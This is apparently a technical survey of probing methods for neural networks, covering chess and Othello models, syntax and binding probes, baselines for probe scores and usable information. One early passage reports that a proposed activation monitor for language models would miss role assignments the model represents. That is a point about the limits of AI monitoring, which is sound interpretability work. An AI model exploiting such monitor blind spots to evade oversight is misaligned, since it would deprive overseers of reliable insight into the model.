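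The argument has one exception, because attention heads copy information between squares. By a late layer, the activation on h4 may already indicate that a rook should land there after the knight move. A weighted sum of h_y can then find the right square without using h_t1. A successful linear probe therefore shows that the network has already combined the two facts and stored the result on the candidate square. If the probe fails, the network may still hold both facts separately.

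Language models provide an example of this exception. A sentence about an AI model tricking its user involves the same concepts as one about a user tricking the model, but with the roles reversed. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) wrote groups of sentences that varied who acted on whom independently of word order. They trained a linear probe to read from a single activation whether a given person was performing or receiving the action. The probe was almost perfect on all three language models they tested, so earlier layers must already have combined the person with the role.

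The result changed when Dawlah and colleagues restricted the probe to a small part of the activation, which other researchers had proposed monitoring because they could translate it into words. The probe did worse on this part than on a random part of the same size. The roles could still have been present as products of activation values, which a linear probe cannot read, so Dawlah and colleagues also ran a quadratic probe, which can multiply those values together. They concluded that a monitor reading only this part would miss role assignments that the model does represent.

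### The bilinear probe

Jenner and colleagues used a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of activations through a learned product:

P(t3 = y | t1) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t1 + c)

Here t3 is the square where the third move lands, and the left-hand side is the probability that this square is y, given t1. U and V are tables of learned weights with 32 rows and 768 columns, and ᵀ means transpose, which turns the columns of a list or table into rows. V reduces the first move's activation to 32 numbers, and U does the same for the candidate's. The probe multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the 32 products. The term c is a learned bias. If it is the same for all candidates, it has no effect, because it cancels in the softmax just as the first move did.

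The probe is called bilinear because, if either activation stays fixed, the score is a weighted sum of the other's entries. The first move now determines the weights that the probe applies to each candidate, so it can change how the candidates rank.

The team obtained t1 from Leela's own output. A second probe of the same form, with its own weights, took the landing square of the third move and predicted the square the piece would come from. It received the correct landing square during training, but the first probe's prediction during testing.

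A linear probe can also avoid the cancellation if it has separate weights for each of the 64 answers. Its input would be all 64 activations, or 49,152 numbers, so it would need 49,152 × 64 = 3,145,728 weights. The bilinear probe's two tables need only 2 × 32 × 768 = 49,152 weights.

| Probe | Weights | Can the first move change the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, same weights for every candidate | 1,536 | Only through the candidate's own activation |
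| Linear, all 64 squares to 64 answers | 3,145,728 | Yes, but the probe must learn each pair of squares separately |
| Bilinear, with one unrestricted 768-by-768 table | 589,824 | Yes, by one rule for all pairs |
| Bilinear, with two 32-by-768 tables | 49,152 | Yes, by one rule for all pairs |

The team trained on 70% of its 22,500 puzzles, or about 15,750. The large linear probe would have about 200 weights for each training puzzle, compared with about three for the bilinear probe, so it could memorise the puzzles much more easily. It also could not apply what it learned about g6 and h4 to f6 and g4, because each pair of squares has its own weights. And it would only add up contributions from different squares, so it could not represent a case where the knight on g6 matters only if a rook can reach h4.

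The comparison is slightly unfair to the linear probe, because the bilinear probe is given the square where the first move lands, while the linear probe has to predict it. The team chose the number 32 to match the size of Leela's attention heads and found that other values worked about equally well.

Some chess networks also use products to choose their moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that the Leela project has adopted. The network computes one list of numbers for each possible starting square and another for each possible destination. It scores a move by multiplying the two lists together and adding up the products, as in the bilinear probe. The scores form a 64-by-64 table that covers almost every move.

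Sums would also work badly for scoring moves. At the start of a game, the scores for g1 to f3 and e2 to e4 would add up to the same total as those for g1 to e4 and e2 to f3. The first two moves are legal and the other two are not, so the network could not score both legal moves above both illegal ones. Since a chess move is a relation between two squares, a network that has to score moves would benefit from storing information in a form that can be read out with products.

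### Syntax trees

Relational probes are older than the work on chess. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for the grammatical structure of whole sentences in ELMo and BERT, two early language networks. Linguists draw this structure as a tree that connects each word to the words it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the tree links "chef" directly to "was", but "store", the word just before "was", is four links away from it.

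The number of links between two words in a parse tree is a distance, so Hewitt and Manning looked for a matching distance between activations. For words i and j, their probe computes ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖². It multiplies the difference between the two activations by a learned matrix B, then sums the squares of the resulting numbers. Training adjusts B until these sums are close to the link counts in sentences parsed by hand. The researcher then recovers the tree by connecting all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance.

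Multiplying out the square shows how this probe relates to the one for chess:

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² = ‖Bh_i‖² + ‖Bh_j‖² − 2 h_iᵀ Bᵀ B h_j

The first two terms each involve one word. Only the last involves both, and it is a bilinear score with the same table on both sides. Using the same table makes the distance from "chef" to "was" equal to the distance from "was" to "chef", so the distance doesn't show which word depends on the other. A second probe therefore predicts each word's depth in the tree from ‖Bh_i‖². A chess probe needs separate tables U and V because a first move and a third move have different roles.

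Hewitt and Manning found suitable transformations for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines, which included word representations that ignore the rest of the sentence. The recovered trees contained errors. Hewitt's post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives examples in which the probe attaches "the" to a verb, which a parser would never do. But the probe placed subjects close to their verbs even when several other nouns stood between them.

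### Names and attributes

Trees connect every word in a sentence, but often a researcher only wants to know which facts belong together. Separate probes might find Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru in a language model's activations without showing who lives where. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) first used linear probes to identify names, countries, occupations and foods from the activations on individual words. They then matched each attribute to the most similar name, using a bilinear score to measure similarity.

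The method relies on an earlier finding that each of these activations is roughly the sum of a part that represents the word itself and a binding vector that works like a tag. Alice and Laos have corresponding tags, as do Bob and Peru. Feng and colleagues assumed that some table H gives a high score to pairs of corresponding tags and a low score to other pairs.

They could have fitted H to labelled pairs, but it would then have reflected only the kinds of tag in their simple training sentences. They took it from the model's own responses instead:

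1. They moved the tags of Alice and Bob to the midpoint between them, and did the same for Laos and Peru. The model could then only guess who lived where, and gave the right answer a probability of about one half.
2. They nudged the name activations in one direction and the country activations in another, with opposite signs for the two people.
3. They measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. It should rise only if the two directions correspond.

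H, the second derivative of this probability with respect to the two nudges, measures how much the effect of one nudge depends on the other. H is zero for any function that is a term for the name plus a term for the country, so the method isolates the part of a relation that such a sum cannot express.

The team tested the probes on passages about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a food. The model was Tulu-2-13b, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, and the matching used only the 50 most important dimensions of H. The probes recovered all six facts in 97% of passages made of simple template sentences like those used in training. This fell to 55% when another model rewrote the sentences as short stories, and to 26% when it translated the stories into Spanish. Most of the individual facts were still right. The Jaccard index (the number of facts shared by the probe's answer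 and the correct one, divided by the number of distinct facts in the two together) was 0.99 for the templates, 0.90 for the stories and 0.78 for the Spanish translations.

When 50 random dimensions replaced those from H, the probes never recovered all six facts and scored 0.33 on templates. A probe would get this score if it found every word but assigned half of the attributes to the wrong person, because its facts and the correct ones would have three in common out of nine distinct facts. The failure was therefore in matching attributes to people, and nearly all of the probes' success at that task came from H.

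The researcher also has to choose which activations to compare. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used probes to track objects moving between boxes in a story, and found that Llama-3.1-70B does not consistently encode every box's contents in the activation on the last word. Facts about different boxes may be stored at different positions, so a failed probe on the last word would not show that the network lacks them.

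### Shared structure in the Othello board

A probe's own directions can also be related to each other. The standard Othello probe learns 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three contents. Its form treats them all as unrelated, even though "mine on B4" and "mine on C4" have something in common.

Lee and colleagues built this structure into a tensor product probe, named after a theory of how networks might store combinations of symbols. The probe learns a list of numbers r_s for each square s, a list f_c for each possible content c, and a linear map M that turns the activation h into a table B = M(h). The score for content c on square s is r_sᵀ B f_c. The probe uses the same three content lists for every square, so it cannot learn a separate meaning of "mine" for each one.

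With 52 numbers per square and two per content, the probe was 99% accurate, about the same as the linear probes. It used 56,582 weights, compared with their 98,304. Compressing the linear probes to about the same size by a standard method that did not separate squares from contents reduced their accuracy to 85%. The lists of numbers for the squares also reflected the layout of the board, since about 60% of the squares with lists closest to a given square's list were its neighbours on the board.

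This probe is still linear in the activation, despite the products in its formula. After training, r_s, f_c and M are fixed, so the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. The probe can detect nothing that an ordinary linear probe could not, and it would not solve the problem of the cancelled first move. However, it also describes how the linear directions relate to one another. Lee and colleagues used the probe's weights to calculate an ordinary linear direction for every square and content, and these directions closely matched those of separately trained linear probes. Before comparing them, they had to remove any part common to all three contents of a square, because it cancels in the softmax.

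### The circularity objection

The bilinear probe used on Leela has almost the same formula that an attention head uses to set how much information moves between two squares. Jenner's team chose this formula after finding a head that often connects the landing squares of the first and third moves. A critic could object that the team modeled the probe on a mechanism it had already found, so the probe was almost guaranteed to succeed.

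The objection is partly right, because the probe and the head are not independent evidence, and a researcher who counts them separately will be overconfident. But the probe could still have failed. Leela's attention scores have a second component, which a small network computes from the whole board, and that component might have linked the two moves. The probe's success showed that a product of the two activations is enough. The team also trained U and V from scratch instead of copying them from the head.

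The other relational probes are circular to different degrees. Hewitt and Manning took their formula from the geometry of trees, before anyone had found a matching mechanism in BERT, so their result was closer to a discovery. Feng and colleagues started from known binding vectors but derived the table from the model's responses. Lee and colleagues already had working linear probes, and they say that their method requires the researcher to know in advance what structure to look for. They don't claim that Othello-GPT itself computes tensor products.

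A more serious problem with copying a known mechanism is that the probe will miss relations that the network stores in some other way. According to Hewitt's post, a probe can only show whether the network encodes something in a form that the probe can extract. Success with one relation is also weak evidence that a probe will work for another. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite work that found linear representations in two language models for relations whose members often appear together in text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. They argue that claims about linear representation make sense only for a specific model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset.

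Testing on held-out data answers part of the objection by ruling out memorisation. But the 30% of puzzles that Jenner's team held out had passed the same filters as the training puzzles, so both sets would share any regularity the filters created. Testing on a different kind of example is more informative. Dawlah and colleagues held out every sentence about a given pair of people, so their probe had to work on words that were not in its training data. Feng and colleagues computed H from passages about two people, then tested it on passages about three. Swapping the tags of the second and third person switched the model's answers as expected, whereas a set of dimensions fitted directly to the two-person passages failed this test. Even so, their similarity score did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

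In chess, the bilinear probe scored 92% on Leela and 15% on the random-network baseline, an untrained copy of Leela. Even 15% is about ten times the accuracy of guessing among 64 squares. The gap shows that training made the third move much easier to read, but not that Leela represents the move itself. Training also improves a network's representation of the current position, including which pieces attack which squares, and a bilinear probe could combine those facts to work out the third move. Separate controls on the probe's capacity address that possibility.

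Neither test shows whether the network has the structure the researcher built into the probe. Testing that requires a baseline that contains the same information without the structure. For their baseline, Lee and colleagues gave every combination of square and content a random list of numbers and represented each board as the sum of its 64 lists. Their tensor product probe was 99% accurate on this random code too, so its accuracy on Othello-GPT could not show that the network organises the board by squares and contents. A version that divided the squares further into rows and columns was also nearly perfect.

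The difference appeared only in the learned weights. For Othello-GPT, the distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their lists were, compared with 24% for the random code. The 24% must come from the form of the probe and the boards that occur in play.

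## Simple features that predict the complex target

A probe with the right label and form can still succeed for the wrong reason. Complex targets usually correlate with simpler features, and a probe that reads only the simpler feature will score well wherever the two agree. In 83% of the puzzles that Jenner's team gave to Leela, the opponent's reply lands on the square that the player has just moved to. A probe for the reply's landing square could therefore reach 83% accuracy by reading the first move, which Leela has to represent to play it. That score would not be evidence that Leela represents the reply.

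Neither held-out puzzles nor a comparison with an untrained network removes this confound, so the researcher has to measure how well the simple features alone predict the complex target.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes comparing every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. Before looking at any probe results, the researcher names a set of simple features, O. The floor is the score of the best possible predictor that uses only O, and the ceiling is the score of the best possible predictor that uses the whole input, I. The difference between them is the headroom. A probe's score can show something beyond the simple features only within this range.

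For a numerical target T, Garg measures scores by R², the share of the target's variance that a predictor accounts for:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is the variance of the target over all examples, Var(T | O) is the variance that remains among examples with the same simple features, and E is the average over examples. If the simple features determine the target, no variance remains and the floor is 1. If they are irrelevant to it, the floor is 0. When the target is a category, such as the contents of a square, accuracy takes the place of R². The normalised score is:

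(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A normalised score of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple features, and 1 means it recovers everything the input allows. Suppose a probe scores 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.7. The normalised score is 0.83 if the floor is 0.1, 0.5 if the floor is 0.5, and 0 if the floor is 0.6.

No probe can truly exceed the ceiling, because the network computes its activations from the input. But a probe can fall below the floor if the activations lack the simple features or encode them in a form the probe can't decode.

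The researcher estimates the floor by training predictors on O. Garg tries a linear model, a small neural network and two versions of gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), then keeps whichever does best on separate data. If these predictors miss something in O, the estimated floor is too low and the normalised score too high. An estimated ceiling that is too low also inflates the score of any probe that beats the floor. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 where it cannot be estimated, which can lower a positive score but not raise it.

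Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes can read the coordinates of named places from the language model Llama-2. Garg set a floor for this result by training predictors on the spelling of the names alone, using short runs of letters. For places around the world, these predictors reached an R² of 0.61, and the probe on the largest model reached 0.91, which closes 77% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. For places in New York City, the predictors reached 0.33 and the probe 0.36. Many of those names contain a borough or a street number, so the probe's score is not evidence that the model has a map of the city.

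### Othello without flips

Othello suits this method because the moves determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. Garg took 1,000 games of random legal moves, sampled eight positions from each, and built three sets of simple features for every square. Each set includes the one before it, and none involves working out which discs flip:

- Position: where the square is and how many moves the players have made.
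- Recency: also whether one of the last four moves was on the square, who made it, and how far the square is from the latest move.
- Placement: also whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago.

The placement set amounts to the board as it would look if no disc had ever flipped, so the headroom above its floor is exactly what the flips add. The table gives the floor from each set and the normalised scores of three probes on Othello-GPT, with the probes' raw accuracies in the column headings.

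| Simple features | Floor | Floor, occupied squares only | Linear probe, black/white (0.745) | Nonlinear probe, black/white (0.89) | Linear probe, mine/theirs (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Recency | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Placement | 0.80 | 0.64 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

The floors in the table are for black and white labels. The floors for the relative encoding are almost the same (0.81 for placement). Always answering "empty" would score 0.46.

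The placement floor is high because discs often keep their original colour. The placement features show exactly which squares are empty, and these make up 46% of all squares. Predictors that used the features also gave the correct colour for 64% of the discs, which fill the other 54%. Their overall accuracy was therefore 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64, or about 0.81.

The linear probe for black and white scores below this floor. Its normalised score is (0.745 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.275 with rounded figures and −0.30 with unrounded ones. If the floor had been set using features only up to the recency ones, the same probe would have scored about 0.25.

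The nonlinear probe recovers 45% of what the flips add. This is probably an underestimate, because Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square. The original nonlinear probe, trained on far more data, was right on 98.3% of squares. Putting that figure into the formula gives about 0.91, but that probe was tested on different games.

With the relative encoding, the linear probe recovers 92% of the headroom above placement. This supports the claim that Othello-GPT linearly represents the effects of flips.

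The size of the negative score depends on how Garg estimated the floor. When Garg allowed only linear predictors, the placement floor for black and white fell from 0.80 to 0.76, and the probe's score rose from −0.30 to −0.07. The floor probably fell because linear predictors, like the linear probe, cannot compute an exclusive-or. The placement features record whether the player to move placed the disc, so a predictor has to combine this with whose turn it is to get the colour. The relative encoding does not require this step, and its linear floor was 0.80, almost as high as without the restriction. The probe scores below the floor either way, but linear predictors are a fairer comparison for a linear probe.

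### Conditional probing

The older practice of subtracting a baseline from a probe's score has a flaw, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) set out to fix in *Conditional probing*. They studied grammatical properties such as parts of speech, for which the obvious baseline B is the word without its context. The word alone is enough to identify "the" as an article, but "run" can be a noun or a verb.

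Suppose that 90% of words have only one possible part of speech and the other 10% have two equally likely ones. A probe on the word alone scores 95%. Suppose also that an activation identifies the part of speech of the ambiguous words but contains no information about the rest. A probe on this activation has to guess for most words, so it might score 40%. Subtracting the baseline gives −55 points, even though the activation resolves the ambiguous words, which the word alone can't do.

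Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. One probe takes the baseline and the activation h together, and the other takes the baseline with zeros in place of the activation:

gain = score(B and h) − score(B and zeros)

In the example, the probe with both inputs scores 100%, a gain of 5 points over the baseline. The activation only has to supply the information that the baseline lacks.

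Conditional probing changed some findings about language models. In the 12-layer model RoBERTa, information about parts of speech seems to fade in the later layers when measured by ordinary subtraction. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word fades, while the information that depends on context lasts much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods gave the same trends.

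Hewitt and colleagues also interpret such a gain as an estimate of how much more of the target a given kind of probe can predict from the activation and the baseline together than from the baseline alone. An activation can't contain more information than the input, in the usual mathematical sense, because the network computes one from the other. But the network can add usable information, and how much is usable depends on the kind of probe. An encrypted message, for example, contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it.

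The simple features in Garg's method depend on the question, whereas Hewitt and colleagues used a layer of the network as their baseline. Garg's method also adds a ceiling. Dividing the conditional gain by the headroom combines the two methods. With perfect predictors, this combined score is never lower than Garg's normalised score, because it doesn't penalise activations for discarding a simple feature.

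In Othello, the two methods agree. For the black and white labels, adding the activation to the placement features changed a linear probe's accuracy from 0.768 to 0.767. For the relative encoding, accuracy rose from 0.808 to 0.989. The activations contain the same board in both cases, but a linear probe again can't compute the exclusive-or needed to recover colour. A conditional gain of zero therefore shows that this kind of probe can't use the activation, which may still contain the information.

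### When headroom vanishes

A probe's score can also fall because the data have changed, with no change in how well the network represents the target. Garg showed this with small transformers trained to combine the results of scientific studies. Each input contained 32 estimates of the same effect and their sampling variances, which measure each estimate's random error. To weight the studies properly, the network also had to infer how much the true effect varied between studies, which the input did not state. The simple features were the sampling variances, and the target was the logarithm of the studies' total precision, a measure of how much they reveal about the effect when correctly weighted.

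On data like the training data, the best network's probe had an R² of 0.64, with a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.82. On noisier studies, its R² fell to 0.40, but the floor rose to 0.09 and the ceiling fell to 0.47. The network recovered 78% of the headroom between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the lower R² is not evidence of a worse representation. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading, because the gain roughly halved, from 0.58 to 0.31.

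Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways. In the proof, the target is a function of the simple features O and a hidden variable Z, which the network has to infer from X, the rest of the input.

One is weak target sensitivity, in which the target hardly depends on the hidden variable and the floor rises towards the ceiling. If L(O) is the fastest rate at which T can change with Z, then:

headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

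The other is weak identification, in which the input reveals little about the hidden variable and the ceiling falls towards the floor. If M is the most that T can change as Z varies, and MI(X; Z | O) is the information that X adds about Z, then:

headroom ≤ M² MI(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

Both can happen when researchers probe for future moves. If nearly every reply in a set of puzzles is a recapture, the floor for the reply is close to 100%, so the probe's accuracy can't reveal that a network calculates replies, even if it does so perfectly. In the earlier example of a knight that is equally likely to go to a3 or c3, the ceiling is 50%.

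When the headroom is small, the normalised score becomes unreliable. Chen and colleagues reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chatbot's activations with 94–98% accuracy. Garg's predictors reached 92–98% from the wording of the conversations, which language models had written to reveal these attributes. For gender, a probe at 0.94 and a floor of 0.92 give a normalised score of 0.27. For education, a probe at 0.96 and a floor of 0.97 give −0.24. Both scores come from differences of one or two points, so neither is much evidence about the model. Conversations that don't give the attribute away would make a better test.

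### Parity as a partial answer

Multi-step targets often have partial answers that take far fewer steps to compute. In the reshuffling task that Li, Guo and Andreas gave to language models, parity (whether the total number of swaps is odd or even) is much easier to compute than the final order of the objects. Each reshuffling is itself odd or even, so a network only has to determine whether the number of odd reshufflings is odd or even. Some of the models developed attention heads that attend almost exclusively to odd reshufflings.

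Three objects have six possible orders, three of each parity, so knowing the parity raises the chance of guessing the order from 1/6 to 1/3. In the models that compute parity first, a probe for the final order gave the right answer an average probability of 1/3 at about the second layer. This is no better than guessing from parity alone, so the probe's normalised score is 0 with parity as the baseline. With random guessing as the baseline, the score is (1/3 − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6) = 0.2, which a researcher might misread as evidence that the network has already done a fifth of the work on the order.

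The same models learned parity for sequences of every training length before they learned the order. On sequences longer than those in training, they still got the parity right at lengths where they had begun to get the order wrong. So a score well above chance can come from parity alone early in training, early in the network or on long inputs.

One experiment separated parity from the rest of the answer by patching activations from a run on one sequence into a run on another whose final order had the same parity, so parity could not explain any change in the output. The models that compute parity first behaved like the others on these pairs, but very differently from them on pairs with opposite parity.

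In some of the other models, linear probes could recover the order but could not recover parity from any layer. A feature that seems to a researcher like an obvious first step may not be one in the network's computation.

With more objects, there are more partial answers, and they add up. Five objects have 120 possible orders:

| What the probe can read | Orders still possible | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
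| Nothing | 120 | 0.8% |
| Parity | 60 | 1.7% |
| Final position of one object | 24 | 4.2% |
| Final position of one object, and parity | 12 | 8.3% |
| Final positions of two objects | 6 | 16.7% |
| Final positions of two objects, and parity | 3 | 33.3% |
| Final positions of three objects | 2 | 50% |
| Final positions of three objects, and parity | 1 | 100% |

One of these combinations appeared in a model trained on five objects, whose activations near the output clustered by parity and the final position of one object. But finding an object's final position means following it through every reshuffling, so it is hardly a simple feature. At some point in the table, the features stop being a simple baseline and become the computation that the researcher wants to detect, and the mathematics doesn't determine where.

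### Preparing for later words

Probes on language models can often predict words that come after the next one, but this may not mean that the models plan ahead. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes between two explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes features for predicting later words, even though they don't help with the next one. With breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next word also happen to help with later ones. For example, a network that has read "She sat down at the piano and" may represent the topic of music to predict "played". A probe could use the same feature to predict "sonata" three words later, even if the network did nothing to prepare for that word.

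Transformers can learn to pre-cache because training on an error at one position also adjusts the computations at earlier positions that contributed to it. Wu and colleagues blocked these adjustments in what they call myopic training, so the network learned to compute at each position only what helped with the prediction there. The ordinary network's advantage over a myopic one measures how much pre-caching helps.

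They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position n, the network receives a random number xₙ from a normal distribution and a switch zₙ that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output:

yₙ = zₙ [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) xₙ

The value of sin(10xₙ) is not useful at position n but may be useful at any of the next ten positions. Computing it at position n is much easier than computing ten sines at once at a later position.

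This task also removes the confound, because a linear probe on the input can recover almost none of the sine. When x follows a standard normal distribution, the average of x sin(bx) is b e^(−b²/2), so for b = 10 the correlation between x and sin(10x) is about 3 × 10⁻²¹. If a linear probe finds the sine in an activation, the network must have computed it.

The probe found sin(10xₙ) after the first of the network's two layers. With p = 0.01, there is about a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will use the value, but the network learned to compute it anyway. The network's error, divided by p, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always predicting zero.

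In ordinary text, Wu and colleagues found mostly breadcrumbs, features computed to predict the next word that also help predict later ones. They trained networks with the design of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and measured their prediction loss, for which lower is better. The ordinary network had a loss of 3.28, and the myopic one, which didn't prepare for later words, had a loss of 3.40. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier text. A network that took its earlier activations from the ordinary one and had only the next word to predict reached 3.26, which suggests that the ordinary network gave up very little accuracy on the next word to help predict later ones.

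The advantage of ordinary training grew with size in a series of models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, so the results don't show how much the largest models prepare for later tokens. The task also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models held information about upcoming tokens only a short way ahead in a grammar task, but further ahead in a path-finding task.

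A myopic network, which is trained to compute only what helps predict the next word at each position, could provide a baseline for probes of future words. Any information about later words in its activations must be breadcrumbs, features that help predict the next word and also happen to predict later ones. But this baseline requires training a second language model.

### Breaking the correlation

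Researchers can sometimes avoid estimating a floor by testing the probe on examples where the simple feature no longer predicts the target. Garg did this in a reanalysis of probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. On statements comparing the sizes of two numbers, the wording alone predicts whether a statement is true with 97–99% accuracy, so a probe's success there is little evidence that it detects truth. But when Garg trained predictors on the wording of those statements and tested them on translations from Spanish, they scored 49%, no better than chance, while the probes scored 97%.

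*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) applies this idea to planning. Google's Gemma-4-31B read descriptions of small networks of states and rewards, then had to choose between two actions, A and B. Sion used a bilinear probe to look for a state the model would have reached if it had made the other choice. Such a probe could succeed by reconstructing the state from other information, so Sion treats reconstruction baselines as part of the definition of what the probe measures. They include predictors that use only the prompt, the model's choice or the activations on the candidate labels.

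These baselines exposed several problems:

1. The original target was the final state on the unchosen path. In all 300 pilot examples, it was the state with the lowest reward in the prompt, so finding it took no planning. Sion replaced it with a state in the middle of the path.
2. The score for the new target counted pairs of examples in which the probe was right both times. The probe scored 2.0%, no better than guessing. A predictor that used seven features of the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%.
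3. The probe had been unable to recognise even labels printed in the prompt, so Sion gave it better representations of the candidates. In exploratory tests, its score rose to 68.8%. But only two states were possible at that depth, one on each path. A control that identified the state on the chosen path and picked the other one scored 81.8%.

Sion then designed pairs of examples in which the model's choice, the candidate labels and the activations on those labels were the same, but the correct answers differed. The activations were the same because the prompts differed only after the labels, and a transformer's activations don't depend on later text. A predictor that uses only the choice, labels and activations must give both examples the same answer, so it can be right about at most one. This proves that its accuracy can't exceed 50%, so the limit can't be an underestimate.

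The probe scored 52.1%, which wasn't significantly above 50% (p = 0.18). It passed two sensitivity checks, scoring 88.6% on a state directly after the chosen action and 75.6% on a later state along the chosen path. These checks make the result more informative than the original failure, though Sion does not take it as proof that the model has no representation of the other path. A higher score would not have proved planning either, because the rest of the prompt still differed within each pair. For example, the model could have worked backwards from the rewards.

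Sion also had to correct the chance level. He had planned to count a pair as a success if the probe was right about both examples, and assumed that guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. But a probe that always gives the two examples opposite answers, choosing at random which gets which, is right about both half of the time. In simulations of this kind of guessing, the planned test gave a false positive every time, so Sion scored each example separately instead.

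### Why the floor is harder to set for complex targets

A researcher can list most of the facts relevant to an Othello disc: where the square is, who played there, how long ago, and which later moves might have flipped the disc. Cues that help predict the third move of a chess combination include undefended pieces, possible checks, blocked escape squares and typical sacrifice patterns. These cues can be combined, and a researcher has no rule for deciding when the list is complete. A target that depends on more of the input generally correlates with more partial facts about that input.

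The simple features may also be hard to separate from the computation. The placement features in Othello leave out the moves that might have flipped a given disc, but a chess position contains everything needed to find the best line, and looking ahead means working it out. If the simple features include a full list of which piece attacks which square, they come close to specifying the position. A perfect predictor could then find the best line from them, so the floor would equal the ceiling. A useful floor for planning therefore has to limit what the predictor can compute as well as what it receives.

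Setting that limit requires judgement. A weak predictor will miss some of the information in the simple features, more likely so when their relation to the target is complicated. The estimated floor is then too low, which makes the network look better than it should. But a very strong predictor may learn to look ahead itself. Jenner's team used a weaker chess network to filter out easy puzzles. This avoids listing the cues by hand, but it doesn't show how far the weaker network looks ahead.

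Othello also has this problem to some extent. Garg notes that a floor that approximated flips would be higher than the placement floor. Othello-GPT seems to compute flips with many fallible rules, such as a neuron that predicts what a move to A4 has flipped. If a researcher added enough of these rules to the simple features, they would eventually reproduce the network's method, and the headroom would disappear even though the network still represented the board just as well.

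Garg reports the score against several nested sets of features instead of looking for a single correct floor. Adding features never lowers the true floor, and a higher floor lowers the normalised score of any probe below the ceiling. If the estimates are accurate, the score against the richest set is therefore an upper limit on the probe's score against any larger set that contains it. This supports the narrower but more defensible claim that the activations reveal more about the target than these particular features do.

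Stable scores across the sets are encouraging, but the next feature could still change them. In Othello, the linear probe's score for black and white dropped only from 0.33 to 0.24 when Garg added recency, then fell to −0.30 with placement.

Nested floors are also better at refuting claims than at confirming them. If any floor scores above the probe, simple features could account for the probe's score, but a probe that beats every floor so far may still fall below the next one. This matters less when the probe's raw score is high. To explain away the relative board probe's 99% accuracy, a floor would have to get almost every flip right, and a predictor that did so would in effect be computing the board. But a few overlooked cues could be enough to account for a plan probe's score of 60%.

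## Probes that compute the answer themselves

A probe can beat every baseline even if the network never computed the target. The activations may contain only the information needed to compute the target, which the probe then computes itself, as Nanda suspected of the first successful Othello probe. More powerful probes are more likely to do this.

### Why information is the wrong measure

In information theory, the mutual information I(T; X) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about T. Let T be the target, S the network's input and R the activations that the network computes from S. The data-processing inequality states that computation cannot add information:

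I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if different sentences never produce exactly the same activations, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves, whatever BERT learned in training. This is because some function can then recover the input from the activations, so no information has been lost. The assumption is mild because activations are long lists of numbers, and two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same ones.

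A chess position determines the best move, so any activations that preserve the position contain all the information needed to find it. A strong enough probe could recover the position from an untrained network's activations and then search for the best move itself, as a chess engine would.

Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe learning a task and the activations encoding it. They recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of the mutual information. But they admit that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the network.

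Pimentel and colleagues' experiments with real probes show that this measure leaves out how easy the information is to extract. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which represents each word without its context, on parts of speech in 11 languages. BERT's activations should contain at least as much information as the word alone, yet in six of the languages the probes extracted slightly less from BERT than from fastText. The largest shortfall was in Turkish, at 4.2% of the total uncertainty. The probes could not extract all the information in BERT's activations with the training data they had. The researchers concluded that the field needs a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

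### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. The researcher first chooses a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty about a target Y that remains after the best of them has seen X is:

H_V(Y | X) = lowest value, over all f in V, of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label y after seeing x, and E is the average over examples. The usable information is the amount by which X reduces this uncertainty, compared with no input (written ∅):

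I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this quantity equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions of a numerical target, with a fixed amount of random error, it equals R² times the target's variance.

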